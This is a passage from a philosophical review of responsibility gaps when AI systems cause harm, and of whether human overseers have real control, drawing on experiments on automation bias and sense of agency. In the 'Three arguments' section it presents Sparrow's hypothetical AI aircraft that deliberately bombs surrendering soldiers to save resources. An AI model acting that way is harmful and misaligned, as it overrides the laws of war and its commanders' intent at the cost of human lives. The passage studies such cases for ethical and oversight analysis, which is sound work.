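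Koecke therefore requires the soldier to be on the loop, able to supervise and intervene, and uses three conditions from a study by the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik. The soldier must understand the system and the situation, which training can achieve. He must be able to choose when to use the system, which he can do because he can switch it off. He must also be able to supervise an attack and cancel it while it is under way. The reactive interface fails this third condition because the signal that fires the gun is the earliest detectable sign of his response, which leaves him no chance to veto it. Koecke concludes that the soldier lacks meaningful human control and that the weapon is unlawful in itself, not only in particular attacks.

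Koecke acknowledges that other lawyers may think the duty of care applies only to particular attacks, in which case states could develop the weapon and restrict its use. Koecke also assumes that the reactive soldier can at most equal the active one. That is plausible for the man with the wolf, but it is an empirical claim, and hesitation can also cause mistakes.

The argument doesn't depend on Libet's conclusion, and it makes little sense unless conscious thought sometimes affects action. The reactive interface is objectionable because it removes the time a soldier would normally have to notice the dead wolf and hold his fire. His fast response may be sensitive to some reasons, such as whether someone is carrying a rifle, but not to those that take longer to recognise. If engineers added a delay of several seconds and a way to cancel, they would largely remove the objection about the veto,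 but also the weapon's advantage in speed.

People can still be responsible for a weapon's shots when they don't control each one. A soldier who knowingly switches on a weapon he can't veto is in a similar position to a drunk driver, and so are the commanders who gave it to him.

An overseer can lose the same kind of control without an implant. If a system approved every prescription unless the physician objected within half a second, she could still switch off the whole system, but she wouldn't have time to read a particular prescription and decide to stop it based on its contents.

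## Do responsibility-gap arguments survive if no one deserves blame?

If an AI system prescribes a cream that burns a patient, and the physician had only half a second to object, she can fairly say that she had no real chance to stop it. The programmers may say that nobody could have predicted this error, and the managers that the AI did well in its tests. If all these excuses are good, there is a responsibility gap. Many writers on AI fear such gaps and see them as a reason to keep humans in charge of important decisions. But responsibility sceptics think that nobody deserves blame for anything, even without AI. If they are right, it is unclear what is lost when AI makes the decision.

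### Three arguments for a gap

Andreas Matthias started the debate in *The responsibility gap* (2004) by asking about machines that keep learning after people start using them. Normally, the operator is responsible if a machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The operator has control because she knows from the manual what to expect.

Matthias imagines an elevator system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it was installed. It learns by trial and error, so it is bound to make some errors, even if it would eventually find the best schedule. His argument is roughly this:

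1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and choosing freely among the available actions.
2. Some machines change their own rules during use, so nobody has enough control over what they do in a particular case.
3. So for some of what these machines do, it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.

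Matthias uses "responsible" to mean either that a person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked (answerability) or that she is a proper target of reactions such as resentment and praise. Many philosophers think resentment is proper only if the person deserves it, so his argument seems to cover basic desert too.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face one when an AI does it.

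1. It is permissible to use a weapon in war only if people can normally, and justly, hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, its programmers and the commanding officer don't control its choices, so it would be unjust to hold them responsible.
3. The weapon isn't responsible either, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
4. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

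Sparrow says that guilt implies that punishment would be appropriate, and he sees retribution as central to punishment. This suggests that his idea of responsibility involves basic desert. But he also says that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were, which is a demand for answerability.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) distinguishes compensating victims from punishing wrongdoers. If a robot injures someone and nobody is at fault, an insurance fund can still pay the victim, or the law can make the manufacturer pay. Danaher thinks it is much harder to satisfy people who want someone to blame.

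1. When an agent causes harm, people want someone who deserves it to suffer for it.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more harm.
3. So people will look for someone to punish for harm that robots cause.
4. In many of these cases, neither the robots nor the people who made them will deserve punishment.
5. So people's desire for retribution will go unsatisfied.

The punishment people want here is the kind that basic desert would justify, but the conclusion is about their desires.

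### What AI would have to take away

AI creates a responsibility gap only if someone is normally responsible when people cause the same kind of harm without AI, and no one is responsible when an AI system causes it. The comparison must use the same sense of "responsible" for both cases, whichever sense a writer has in mind.

The word "normally" is needed because many ordinary accidents are nobody's responsibility. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and during a sandstorm the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. AI matters here only if it makes such cases more common or extends them to decisions for which someone used to be responsible.

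Now suppose that no one ever deserves blame in the basic sense. Then a drunk surgeon who disfigures a patient deserves no more blame than the people who built the acne AI. No one deserves blame when AI causes harm, but the same is true when a person does. So a hospital that replaced the surgeon with a machine would not lose anyone who could have deserved blame.

For the same reason, putting a human in the loop could not restore deserved blame. Someone who is unsure about scepticism should still give this reason for oversight some weight, because people may deserve blame and AI may make it harder to find anyone who does.

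### Four gaps and the same test

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Each gap needs a separate assessment of whether the argument based on it survives if no one deserves blame.

People are culpable when they are to blame for wrongdoing because of what they intended, knew or controlled. One example where culpability may be hard to establish is a car whose automated driving system comes from one company, its digital systems from another and its machine learning from a third. The system also learns from other people's driving, while public agencies set standards and license drivers. After an avoidable crash, each party may have a good excuse. Large organisations produced cases like this before AI, but opaque software makes it even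 harder to show that anyone foresaw the harm or could have prevented it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether culpability makes sense at all, partly because of neuroscience. They still want to keep practices of blame, and some of their reasons don't depend on desert. For example, if engineers expect to have a good excuse for any crash, they have less incentive to make their cars safe. Someone who doubts that anyone deserves blame can agree that this is a loss. If no one deserves blame, there is no gap in deserved blame, but there is still a gap in incentives, which a government might reduce by penalising companies that skip safety tests.

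Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to others in some circumstances, so it is close to answerability. The gap appears when a doctor relies on an AI for a diagnosis and can't tell the patient why the diagnosis is right. Sceptics such as Pereboom accept that a doctor who makes her own diagnosis can be asked to justify it. This gap survives their view because she can answer and the doctor who relies on the AI can't. The evidence that people invent reasons for their choices weakens this contrast, since a doctor may be wrong about what led her to a diagnosis. But she can still defend it by pointing to a shadow on the scan, while an AI may have relied on a pattern that no one can identify.

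Public accountability is officials' duty to explain their actions to a public forum, such as a parliament. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that AI moves decisions towards software experts, often at private companies, whose work is harder for the public to examine. The Dutch tax authority, for example, used software to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of fraud or error. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials had to review the high-scoring applications by hand but received no information about why the software had flagged them. Their review didn't close the gap in public accountability, because they couldn't explain the suspicion to the family or to anyone else.

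This gap doesn't depend on whether anyone deserves blame. In many countries, a minister must answer in parliament for mistakes her department made before she took office, even though nobody thinks she deserves blame for them.

Active responsibility is the duty to promote goals that society shares, including the prevention of harm. A gap arises when the people who build or use an AI system don't recognise this duty, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it, as when a manager considers only the system's technical benefits. Sceptics can accept the duty because it concerns what people should do next, and Gogoshin's front-end control is one way to carry it out. It is less clear that AI makes people worse at fulfilling the duty. To show that, researchers would have to compare AI developers with, say, the developers of drugs or aircraft.

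The table shows where AI can make things worse than they would be without it.

| Sense of responsibility | If people sometimes deserve blame | If no one ever deserves blame |
|---|---|---|
| Basic desert | AI can create a gap | AI makes no difference |
| Blame as an incentive to take care | AI can create a gap | AI can create a gap |
| Moral accountability (answerability) | AI can create a gap | AI can create a gap |
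| Public accountability | AI can create a gap | AI can create a gap |
| Active responsibility | AI can create a gap | AI can create a gap |

Whether AI does create a gap depends on the system and the people around it. Scepticism changes only the entry for basic desert.

Two challenges would go further than removing blame. If brain research showed that conscious reasoning never affects what people do, doctors could not properly answer for their own diagnoses either, so less would be lost by letting AI make them. The experiments so far don't show this. The second challenge is philosophical. Ishtiyaque Haji argues that people have a duty to do something only if they could either do it or not do it. If determinism removes that ability, it removes duties, including the duty to explain, as well as blame. Pereboom replies that telling someone what she ought to do can still recommend the best course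 and move her to take it, even if it turns out that she couldn't. This seems enough to justify continuing to ask people for explanations, though it weakens the claim that they owe them.

Matthias says in a footnote that the debate about determinism doesn't affect his problem, which is the practical one of how a society assigns responsibility. He is right if responsibility means having to explain what happened, but not if it means deserving blame. His own condition for control mentions choosing among available alternatives, and some philosophers think that nobody has alternatives in a determined world. Matthias also wants to avoid the injustice of holding people responsible for machines they couldn't control, but a sceptic would say that people don't deserve blame for the machines they could control either.

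### Sparrow's condition without desert

If sceptics are right that no one deserves blame, and "responsible" means deserving blame, then no one can justly be held responsible for any death in war. A soldier who shot a prisoner with a rifle would not deserve blame, so rifles would fail Sparrow's condition along with autonomous aircraft. The condition would rule out all war. A pacifist might accept that, but the condition would then give no reason to ban autonomous weapons in particular, and Sparrow doesn't object to existing guided missiles on these grounds.

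To save the argument, a sceptic could base the condition on the explanation that relatives are owed. Using a weapon would then be permissible only if someone can normally explain why it killed the people it did. An artillery officer whose shell lands in the wrong place can say what she was aiming at and what went wrong. An officer who releases a weapon that picks its own targets can explain why she released it, but perhaps not why it bombed soldiers who were surrendering.

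The restated argument supports a weaker conclusion because engineers may be able to meet its condition. They could restrict the weapon to a few kinds of target and make it record what led to each attack. The dead man's relatives might object that a record of sensor readings isn't a person's reason for killing him. If the condition requires a person's reason, someone has to choose or approve each target.

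Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a while. He expects armies to abandon this requirement because combat is getting faster and enemies can disrupt the link between a weapon and its operator. He also thinks approval may not fully solve the problem. A fighter pilot may rely on a display on which an AI has marked other aircraft as friends or foes. If the AI is wrong and the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft, the pilot can tell the victims' relatives only that the display marked it as a foe, not why it did.

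Sparrow has a second reason for his condition that doesn't depend on desert. If nobody could identify those responsible for war crimes, courts couldn't prosecute them, and armies would probably fight more brutally. A sceptic who accepts deterrence can use this reason. But it supports punishing commanders for what they can control, such as releasing an untested weapon near civilians, and doesn't require a culprit for every death.

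The sceptic also needs a different reason for saying that the weapon itself isn't responsible. Sparrow argues that it isn't because it can't suffer, but a sceptic doesn't think wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Sparrow notes that punishment aimed at reform may not have to involve suffering. Engineers can reform a machine by retraining it. A sceptic could instead say that a weapon can't take part in a moral conversation. That claim was safer in 2007, before AI models could discuss their reasons at length. The sceptic would now have to argue that the models don't really grasp those reasons.

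In his later paper *Robots and respect*, Sparrow puts more weight on respect for the enemy. He says the strongest form of this argument requires the robot itself to do the killing. If the robot is only an officer's means of killing, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention. Neither version needs basic desert. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reply that respect doesn't require an individual to be responsible for every death, and that it matters more whether the weapons distribute risk fairly. Someone sceptical of basic desert can accept either Sparrow's argument or this reply.

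### A desire with no proper object

Danaher's argument holds up better, because people may want retribution whether or not anyone deserves it. He admits that a retributivist, who thinks wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve it, needn't see any moral gap, since if nobody deserves punishment for what a robot did, nobody is escaping punishment they deserve. He is concerned with the mismatch between what people want and what would be right.

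If scepticism is true, the mismatch between people's desire for retribution and the lack of anyone who deserves it extends to every crime. But AI can still make a practical difference. After an ordinary murder, people usually find someone they believe deserves to suffer, and a court may satisfy them by punishing that person, even if their belief is false. After a robot causes a death, they may find no one whose punishment would satisfy them.

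Danaher expects three consequences. People may make scapegoats of programmers who did nothing wrong, or companies may make robots look more human so that people blame the robots instead. If the courts keep failing to convict anyone, some people may lose trust in the law and take revenge themselves. People may also take opponents of retribution more seriously. A sceptic would welcome the third consequence but has reason to fear the others, since scapegoats suffer without any benefit that could justify it. A human overseer would be an easy scapegoat if her name was on the approval but she had little control over the decision.

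Some writers want to close Danaher's gap by making senior managers at technology companies answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops. Danaher warns that this can be unfair. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for atrocities by his troops in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he may not have known what they were doing.

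The argument also depends on how strong the desire for retribution is. Danaher cites research in which people pay to punish those who break a group's rules and choose punishments to fit the offender's blameworthiness, even when they say they favour deterrence. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, describe the evidence as mixed because other psychologists have found signs that punishment serves social purposes such as changing behaviour. The two findings are compatible, since people could have evolved a desire for retribution because it has useful effects.

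### Kraaijeveld's debunking argument

In 2020 the philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld used that possibility against the retribution gap. Adapting an argument by Isaac Wiegman, he reasons as follows:

1. People have an intuition that punishing a wrongdoer has value apart from any good it does.
2. Anger produces this intuition, and anger evolved because punishing people had good effects, such as deterring them from doing harm again.
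3. So the process that produces the intuition doesn't track any value that punishment has apart from its effects.
4. So having the intuition is not evidence that punishment has such value.

Kraaijeveld concludes that people shouldn't act on the intuition when a robot causes harm and no one is to blame. His example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018. People near Phoenix later threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. The vans belonged to another company, Waymo, and neither they nor their drivers were involved in Herzberg's death.

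People can't stop an intuition from arising, but Kraaijeveld thinks they can train themselves not to follow it. They could rehearse a plan such as "If a robot causes harm and I can't find anyone to blame, I will think that retribution isn't the right response." Psychologists have used similar plans to reduce racial bias.

Kraaijeveld infers from the evolutionary purpose of retributive intuitions that they are unreliable, but the same reasoning may discredit intuitions that most people would keep. Parents' love for their children probably evolved because it helped the children survive, but few people conclude that children matter only because of the effects of loving them. Evolution presumably also shaped the feeling that suffering is bad, on which theories that justify punishment by its consequences rely. A defender of Kraaijeveld would need to explain why the reasoning discredits only retributive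 intuitions.

Even if Kraaijeveld's argument works, it removes only one kind of support for retribution, and Kraaijeveld accepts that another argument might justify it. Danaher also never used retributive intuitions to prove that retribution is right, since the retribution gap he describes requires only that people have them. Kraaijeveld's main achievement is to shift the question from where to find a culprit to how people should handle their desire to find one.

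His practical advice is untested for harm that robots cause. People who have trained themselves to stop looking for a culprit might give up too soon, which would benefit a company that had hidden a fault. The Arizona example is suggestive, but the attackers may have been objecting to companies testing cars on their streets.

None of this depends on a view of free will, and a sceptic could use Kraaijeveld's argument to explain why so many people want retribution.

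### Whom people blame

Sparrow writes that people "typically baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible machine. Kneer and Christen tested this with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Everyone read a version of Sparrow's story, in which a general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. For some participants the pilot was an experienced human, and for others it was an AI system capable of making its own decisions. Participants used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

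Participants judged the act about equally wrong whether the general sent a human pilot or an AI. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, by about 0.9 standard deviations, which psychologists count as a large difference. Even so, the AI's average moral responsibility rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not clearly different from it in Japan. Participants held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, by about 0.65 standard deviations, though still less responsible than the human pilot. The average of the pilot's and the general's ratings didn't differ significantly between the two versions.

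In response to the AI, people moved some of the responsibility from the pilot to the general and assigned a good deal to the machine, rather than deciding that nobody was responsible. Kneer and Christen think this supports Danaher's claim that people want someone to blame even where philosophers see no proper target. People's willingness to blame machines also gives manufacturers an opportunity to shift blame onto their products.

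The survey is weaker evidence that people want retribution, because participants rated moral responsibility and were never asked whether anyone should suffer. A participant who thought that the general should explain himself and lose his command could have given him a 7. Averaging separate ratings of the pilot and the general also doesn't show how participants would judge the two together. And if people are content to blame the machine, their desire for a culprit is satisfied by the wrong target, rather than going unsatisfied as Danaher predicted.

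### Are the gaps absent, harmless or closable?

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no responsibility gap, because responsibility is a flexible set of practices that people can extend to new kinds of machine. Correcting a faulty system and questioning its developers might then count as holding someone or something responsible. A sceptic can accept this reply because it doesn't require anyone to deserve blame. But it may change the question, because correcting the acne AI would protect the next patient without giving the burned patient an explanation.

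Lauwaert and Oimann deny that losing control over a machine is enough to create a responsibility gap. They compare its user to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver couldn't control the car during the seizure, but he knew he might have one and chose to drive. In their view he is morally responsible, and so is a commander who uses an autonomous weapon knowing that it might kill civilians. They say the same of an officer who arms a child. Sparrow uses child soldiers to argue that a gap does arise, because the officer doesn't control the child's choices and the child is too young to be responsible for them.

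The comparison is most convincing when the original risk was unreasonable, as it was with the drunk driver. A hospital that tests an AI thoroughly may be more like a careful driver whose tyre bursts. Lauwaert and Oimann also accept that there may be a responsibility gap if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Their conditions are that a person helps cause the harm, can weigh her options and decide, and knows or should know what might happen. A compatibilist would find these familiar. A sceptic would deny that meeting them makes the driver deserve blame, but could agree that the driver should answer for his choice and perhaps give up driving. So the reply depends on a view of free will only if the reply is meant to show that someone deserves blame.

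In a 2022 article, Peter Königs argues that those who warn of responsibility gaps haven't made clear when the gaps occur or shown why anyone should worry about them. He doubts that gaps would have the bad consequences people fear or would make a war unjust. Neither objection depends on whether people have free will. His doubts about the harm are most convincing for basic desert, since it is hard to say what a society loses when nobody deserves to suffer for an accident. They are less convincing for public accountability, because the Dutch families had a clear interest in knowing why the authorities suspected them.

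Lauwaert and Oimann also argue that a gap needn't be harmful. One purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent harm, and a programmer may be able to prevent the next error by repairing the system. Another is to affirm the victim's dignity, which people can also do at a funeral. Both points hold even if scepticism is true, and they resemble what sceptics say about human wrongdoing. But relatives don't learn at a funeral why the victim died, and a programmer who doesn't understand an error may be unable to fix it.

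Danaher himself argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps are welcome. When every option is terrible, as when a hospital has one organ for two dying patients, the person who chooses carries a heavy burden. Delegating the choice to a machine could relieve her of it. This might help even if she wouldn't deserve blame, because people feel guilty in such cases anyway. But then no person would have considered the patients' claims.

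Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose closing the gap in advance by having a senior commander agree to accept blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons do under her command. Maximilian Kiener objects that blame requires fault. If the commander did nothing wrong, her agreement can't make blame appropriate, and if she did something wrong, she was to blame even without the agreement. The objection seems right about deserved blame, though a sceptic would say that she wouldn't deserve blame even if she were at fault.

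Kiener thinks people can take on answerability instead, even after the harm has happened. Someone who was involved in building or using the system can declare that she will answer for the harm, which gives her a duty to explain what happened, check on the victim and try to prevent it from happening again. Kiener compares this to promising, which also creates a new duty.

Following David Owens's account of promises, he argues that such a power exists because it serves important interests. An injured person has an interest in being owed an explanation and in being able to decide whether to insist on it. Without that, others treat the injury like damage to an object. People who were involved may also want to be able to help in this way. Those closest to the outcome, or whose contribution mattered most, are usually best placed to do so, while a stranger who claimed responsibility would only insult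 the victim.

Kiener's proposal doesn't depend on free will in the sense that sceptics reject. Someone who makes a promise is bound by it even if earlier causes led her to make it, and taking on answerability could work the same way. Kiener acknowledges that the proposal leaves any gap in deserved blame open and that people may decline to come forward. Employers can reduce such refusals by making answerability a condition of certain jobs.

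In the Utah pilot, the company has already agreed to be responsible for running and monitoring its service. It could also name someone who must answer to patients when the AI harms them. The burned patient would then have someone to ask, but that person could answer him properly only if she had records of what the AI relied on and enough time and knowledge to understand them.

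## Do human overseers have the control that responsibility requires?

A physician may have enough time and knowledge to answer for the prescriptions she writes in her own clinic, but too little of both when she approves an AI's prescriptions on a screen. No theory of free will rules this out. If compatibilists are right that people are responsible because they respond to reasons, she may do so in ordinary life and still be unable to on her fortieth case of the day. Libertarians face the same problem, since an undetermined choice doesn't help the patient if the physician didn't know about his allergy. Responsibility sceptics also need to know how much control she had, because it is pointless to ask her to improve a decision she couldn't affect.

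Psychologists have studied both how much control people feel they have when they work with machines and how often they catch a machine's mistakes.

### Measuring the feeling of control

The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Researchers can ask people to rate it, but people tend to take credit for good results and disown bad ones. Many researchers therefore measure it through intentional binding, which Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported in 2002. When people press a key on purpose and a tone follows, the press and the tone seem closer together in time than they were. According to *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019), the effect disappears if the movement is involuntary.

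In the original method, people use a Libet clock to report when they pressed the key or heard the tone. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) explains that this method shows how far each event seems to shift. A simpler method is to ask people how long the interval between the key press and the tone was. Researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

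Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used the simpler method to study supervision. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, with no particular expertise in flying, watched a simulated aircraft follow its flight path. When another aircraft got in the way, the computer pointed it out. The next steps were to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and press a button to put it into effect. The researchers compared four levels of automation:

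- The participant chose the heading, entered it and pressed the button.
- The computer chose the heading, and the participant entered it and pressed the button.
- The computer chose and entered the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
- The computer did everything while the participant watched.

A message then appeared after 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds to report whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the delay. After nine trials at each level, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre.

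The more the computer did, the longer the delay seemed and the lower participants rated their own part. Within each person, the correlation between the two measures across the four levels averaged −0.84. But each of these correlations rests on only four points, and automation had no clear effect on the estimates when the delay was 0.75 seconds. The fully automatic level also differed in that participants timed the delay from a light and a sound instead of from their own button press.

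The level at which participants only pressed the button is the closest to approving an AI's prescription. They made the same final movement as people who had chosen the heading themselves, but accurately felt less responsible for the result because they had contributed less. Berberian and colleagues showed that people's feelings can follow their actual involvement when it changes in obvious ways. They left for later research whether people who feel more in control also perform better.

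### When the feeling and the control diverge

Assistance can also make people feel more in control while giving them less. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) describes a pointing task by Wen and others in which a computer ignored participants' incorrect commands. Participants felt more in control than when the computer carried out every command, probably because they performed better. According to another group, such help stops increasing the sense of agency once automation exceeds about 90%, when people can no longer credit themselves with the result.

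Vantrepotte and colleagues also ran an experiment, analysing data from 34 people who had to avoid a moving cloud of dots by pressing a left or right key. In half of the trials, the computer chose the key and participants had to press it. Binding was stronger when the computer displayed its confidence in each answer, and it varied with the computer's reliability only when that confidence was displayed. Such a display can help people decide when to pay attention, but it gave participants no power to change the answer in the trials where the computer chose.

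In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) studied what happens when one person decides and another acts. Groups of three women took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent pressed one of two keys, one of which gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent €0.05. In one condition, the agent chose which key to press while the commander watched. In the other, the commander ordered her to give a shock or not, and both earned money for each shock. A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after each press, and the agent and commander each estimated the delay.

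| | Agent chose | Commander gave orders |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's average estimate | 437 ms | 487 ms |
| Commander's average estimate | 475 ms | 477 ms |

Agents gave longer estimates under orders than when they chose for themselves, and rated their responsibility at 41% rather than 89%. Commanders rated their responsibility for the shocks they ordered at about 82%, but their estimates were almost the same as when they only watched. If binding measured responsibility, nobody would have been responsible for the ordered shocks. More plausibly, binding depends partly on making the movement oneself. People who set an AI's limits in advance are in a position similar to the commanders', so a lack of binding wouldn't show that they lack control or responsibility.

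*The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared 39 civilian students with 38 junior officer cadets. The civilians showed stronger binding when they chose whether to give a shock than when they followed orders. The cadets showed no such difference, because their binding was weak even when they were free to choose. In a second experiment, 30 senior cadets showed the same difference as the civilians, but 28 junior cadets and 27 privates didn't.

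Caspar and colleagues suggest that working under orders weakens the sense of agency and that training as an officer may restore it. They compared different people rather than following the same ones over time, so the groups may have differed from the start. But junior cadets who stayed in the military had a weaker sense of agency than those who left, which makes it less likely that the senior cadets were just the ones who had always felt more in control. Reviewers whose employer expects them to agree with an AI might also lose some of their sense of agency, though these experiments did not test people reviewing an AI.

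*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. In the study, 274 people watched ten videos of a delivery drone getting into trouble. They had seven seconds to choose among six actions or reject them all. An AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving different participants with six, four, two or only one option. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always available.

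Participants with one option chose correctly more often and decided faster, but they felt less responsible for a crash. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six and were no more accurate. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as people keep a meaningful choice. They warn against pseudo-choices, which seem to let a person intervene but make no real difference.

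The last video in the drone study shows how easily people can mistake having more options for having more control. Every action in it led to a crash, so that all participants would experience a bad outcome before answering the questions about responsibility. People with six options therefore had no more power to save the drone than people with one, yet they felt more responsible. That feeling may have reflected the earlier videos, but it can't have come from greater control over the final crash.

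Binding has its own problems as a measure. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, cites evidence that it can occur when people see one event as the cause of another, or can predict the effect, even if nobody acted intentionally. It also often doesn't match people's reports of their control. Kong adds that researchers usually measure control over movements and their effects, while generative AI can influence people earlier, as they form a decision. A physician might feel fully in control of her click and its consequences even though the AI supplied the judgment behind it. Kong proposes measuring people's sense of having made the decision themselves, but this is still mostly a plan for future experiments.

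A weak sense of agency can still be a useful warning. In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) review evidence linking it to poorer monitoring of one's own errors and less attention to events. They also acknowledge that the feeling of control can be an illusion, so a hospital would still need to test whether a physician's decisions change with the facts.

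### Do reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

When a system is usually right, it makes sense for people to direct their attention elsewhere. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that this makes automation bias more likely with reliable systems. If nothing goes wrong for a while, people may develop what two earlier researchers called "learned carelessness".

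Medical expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct answer about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

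Training people to use AI may not be enough either. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of such training. The physicians diagnosed six written cases with help from a language model. For half of them, the researchers put errors into the model's advice on three of the cases. These physicians scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

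People can follow bad advice even after reaching a better judgment themselves. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two simulations of drone warfare in which people classified ambiguous images as enemies or civilians. An artificial agent then agreed or disagreed at random, though participants didn't know this, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the agent disagreed, participants reversed themselves in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The task deliberately left them uncertain and didn't imitate real military targeting, so trained staff with better images may reverse themselves less often.

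People can look straight at a hazard and still fail to respond. In a 2018 study by Trent Victor and colleagues, people supervised a highly reliable self-driving system on a test track for half an hour. Then the car ahead swerved, revealing an obstacle. Reminders had kept the drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, but 21 of 76 hit the obstacle while looking at it. Many of them had apparently expected the car to deal with it.

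Mistakes are also harder to find when they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for tools hidden among other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. This suggests that reviewers may get worse at finding an AI's errors as the AI makes fewer of them.

Catching some errors isn't enough to make review worthwhile, because reviewers also change correct answers. Suppose the AI is right in a proportion *a* of cases. The reviewer corrects a proportion *c* of its errors and wrongly changes a proportion *w* of its correct answers. After review, the proportion of correct decisions is

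*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

If the AI is right 95% of the time, and the reviewer corrects half of its errors but wrongly changes 2% of its correct answers, review raises accuracy slightly, to 95.6% (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.956). If the AI improves to 99% and the reviewer stays the same, review lowers accuracy to about 97.5%. Review may still be worth having, because some mistakes are more serious than others. For example, catching a dangerous allergy can matter much more than wrongly rejecting a suitable acne cream, which usually does little harm.

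The experimental evidence fits this calculation. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in a 2024 analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. Most of the experiments were not designed to test oversight, and they used older AI systems. Today's systems are more accurate at many tasks, which by the same calculation makes it harder for a reviewer to improve the results unless she concentrates on the cases where the AI is weakest.

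Human reviewers do sometimes avoid acting on a system's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect use software that scores the risk to the child. A fault made the software display some incorrect scores, and in 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones. The staff had other information about the families and could disregard the score.

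Sterz and colleagues describe another promising design, in which the system offers a short list of answers that very probably includes the correct one. If the list has only one answer, the system acts by itself. Otherwise, a person chooses from the list. This has made decisions more accurate in some tasks.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues describe the results on oversight as mixed. They assume that its main purpose is to reduce risk and propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

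1. Causal power: she can make a difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none.
2. Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including which risks are present and what she could do about them.
3. Self-control: she can decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.
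4. Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risks, with proper regard for other interests.

The conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. None explicitly requires undetermined choice. A libertarian might read that requirement into the third condition, self-control, but its footnote refers to guidance control, Fischer and Ravizza's compatibilist notion. Even a reflex can count as self-controlled, as when an overseer hits the stop button on a robot that is about to injure a worker. An overseer can therefore meet this condition without first deliberating consciously, which makes the timing of Libet's hand movements even less relevant.

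Sterz and colleagues also claim that the first three conditions are what moral responsibility requires, so an effective overseer is simply a responsible one with fitting intentions. This seems wrong in some cases. In the Frankfurt case, the hidden device left the physician no power to prevent the harm, but Fischer and Ravizza would still blame her. The drunk driver lacks self-control when he crashes, but is still responsible. The four conditions therefore work better as a test of whether oversight will protect anyone than as a complete test of who is to blame.

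In the first stage of the Utah pilot, a physician has clear causal power because she can refuse approval. Her epistemic access depends partly on what the company has told her about the AI's weaknesses. Her self-control depends partly on how many cases she must review per hour and how tired she is.

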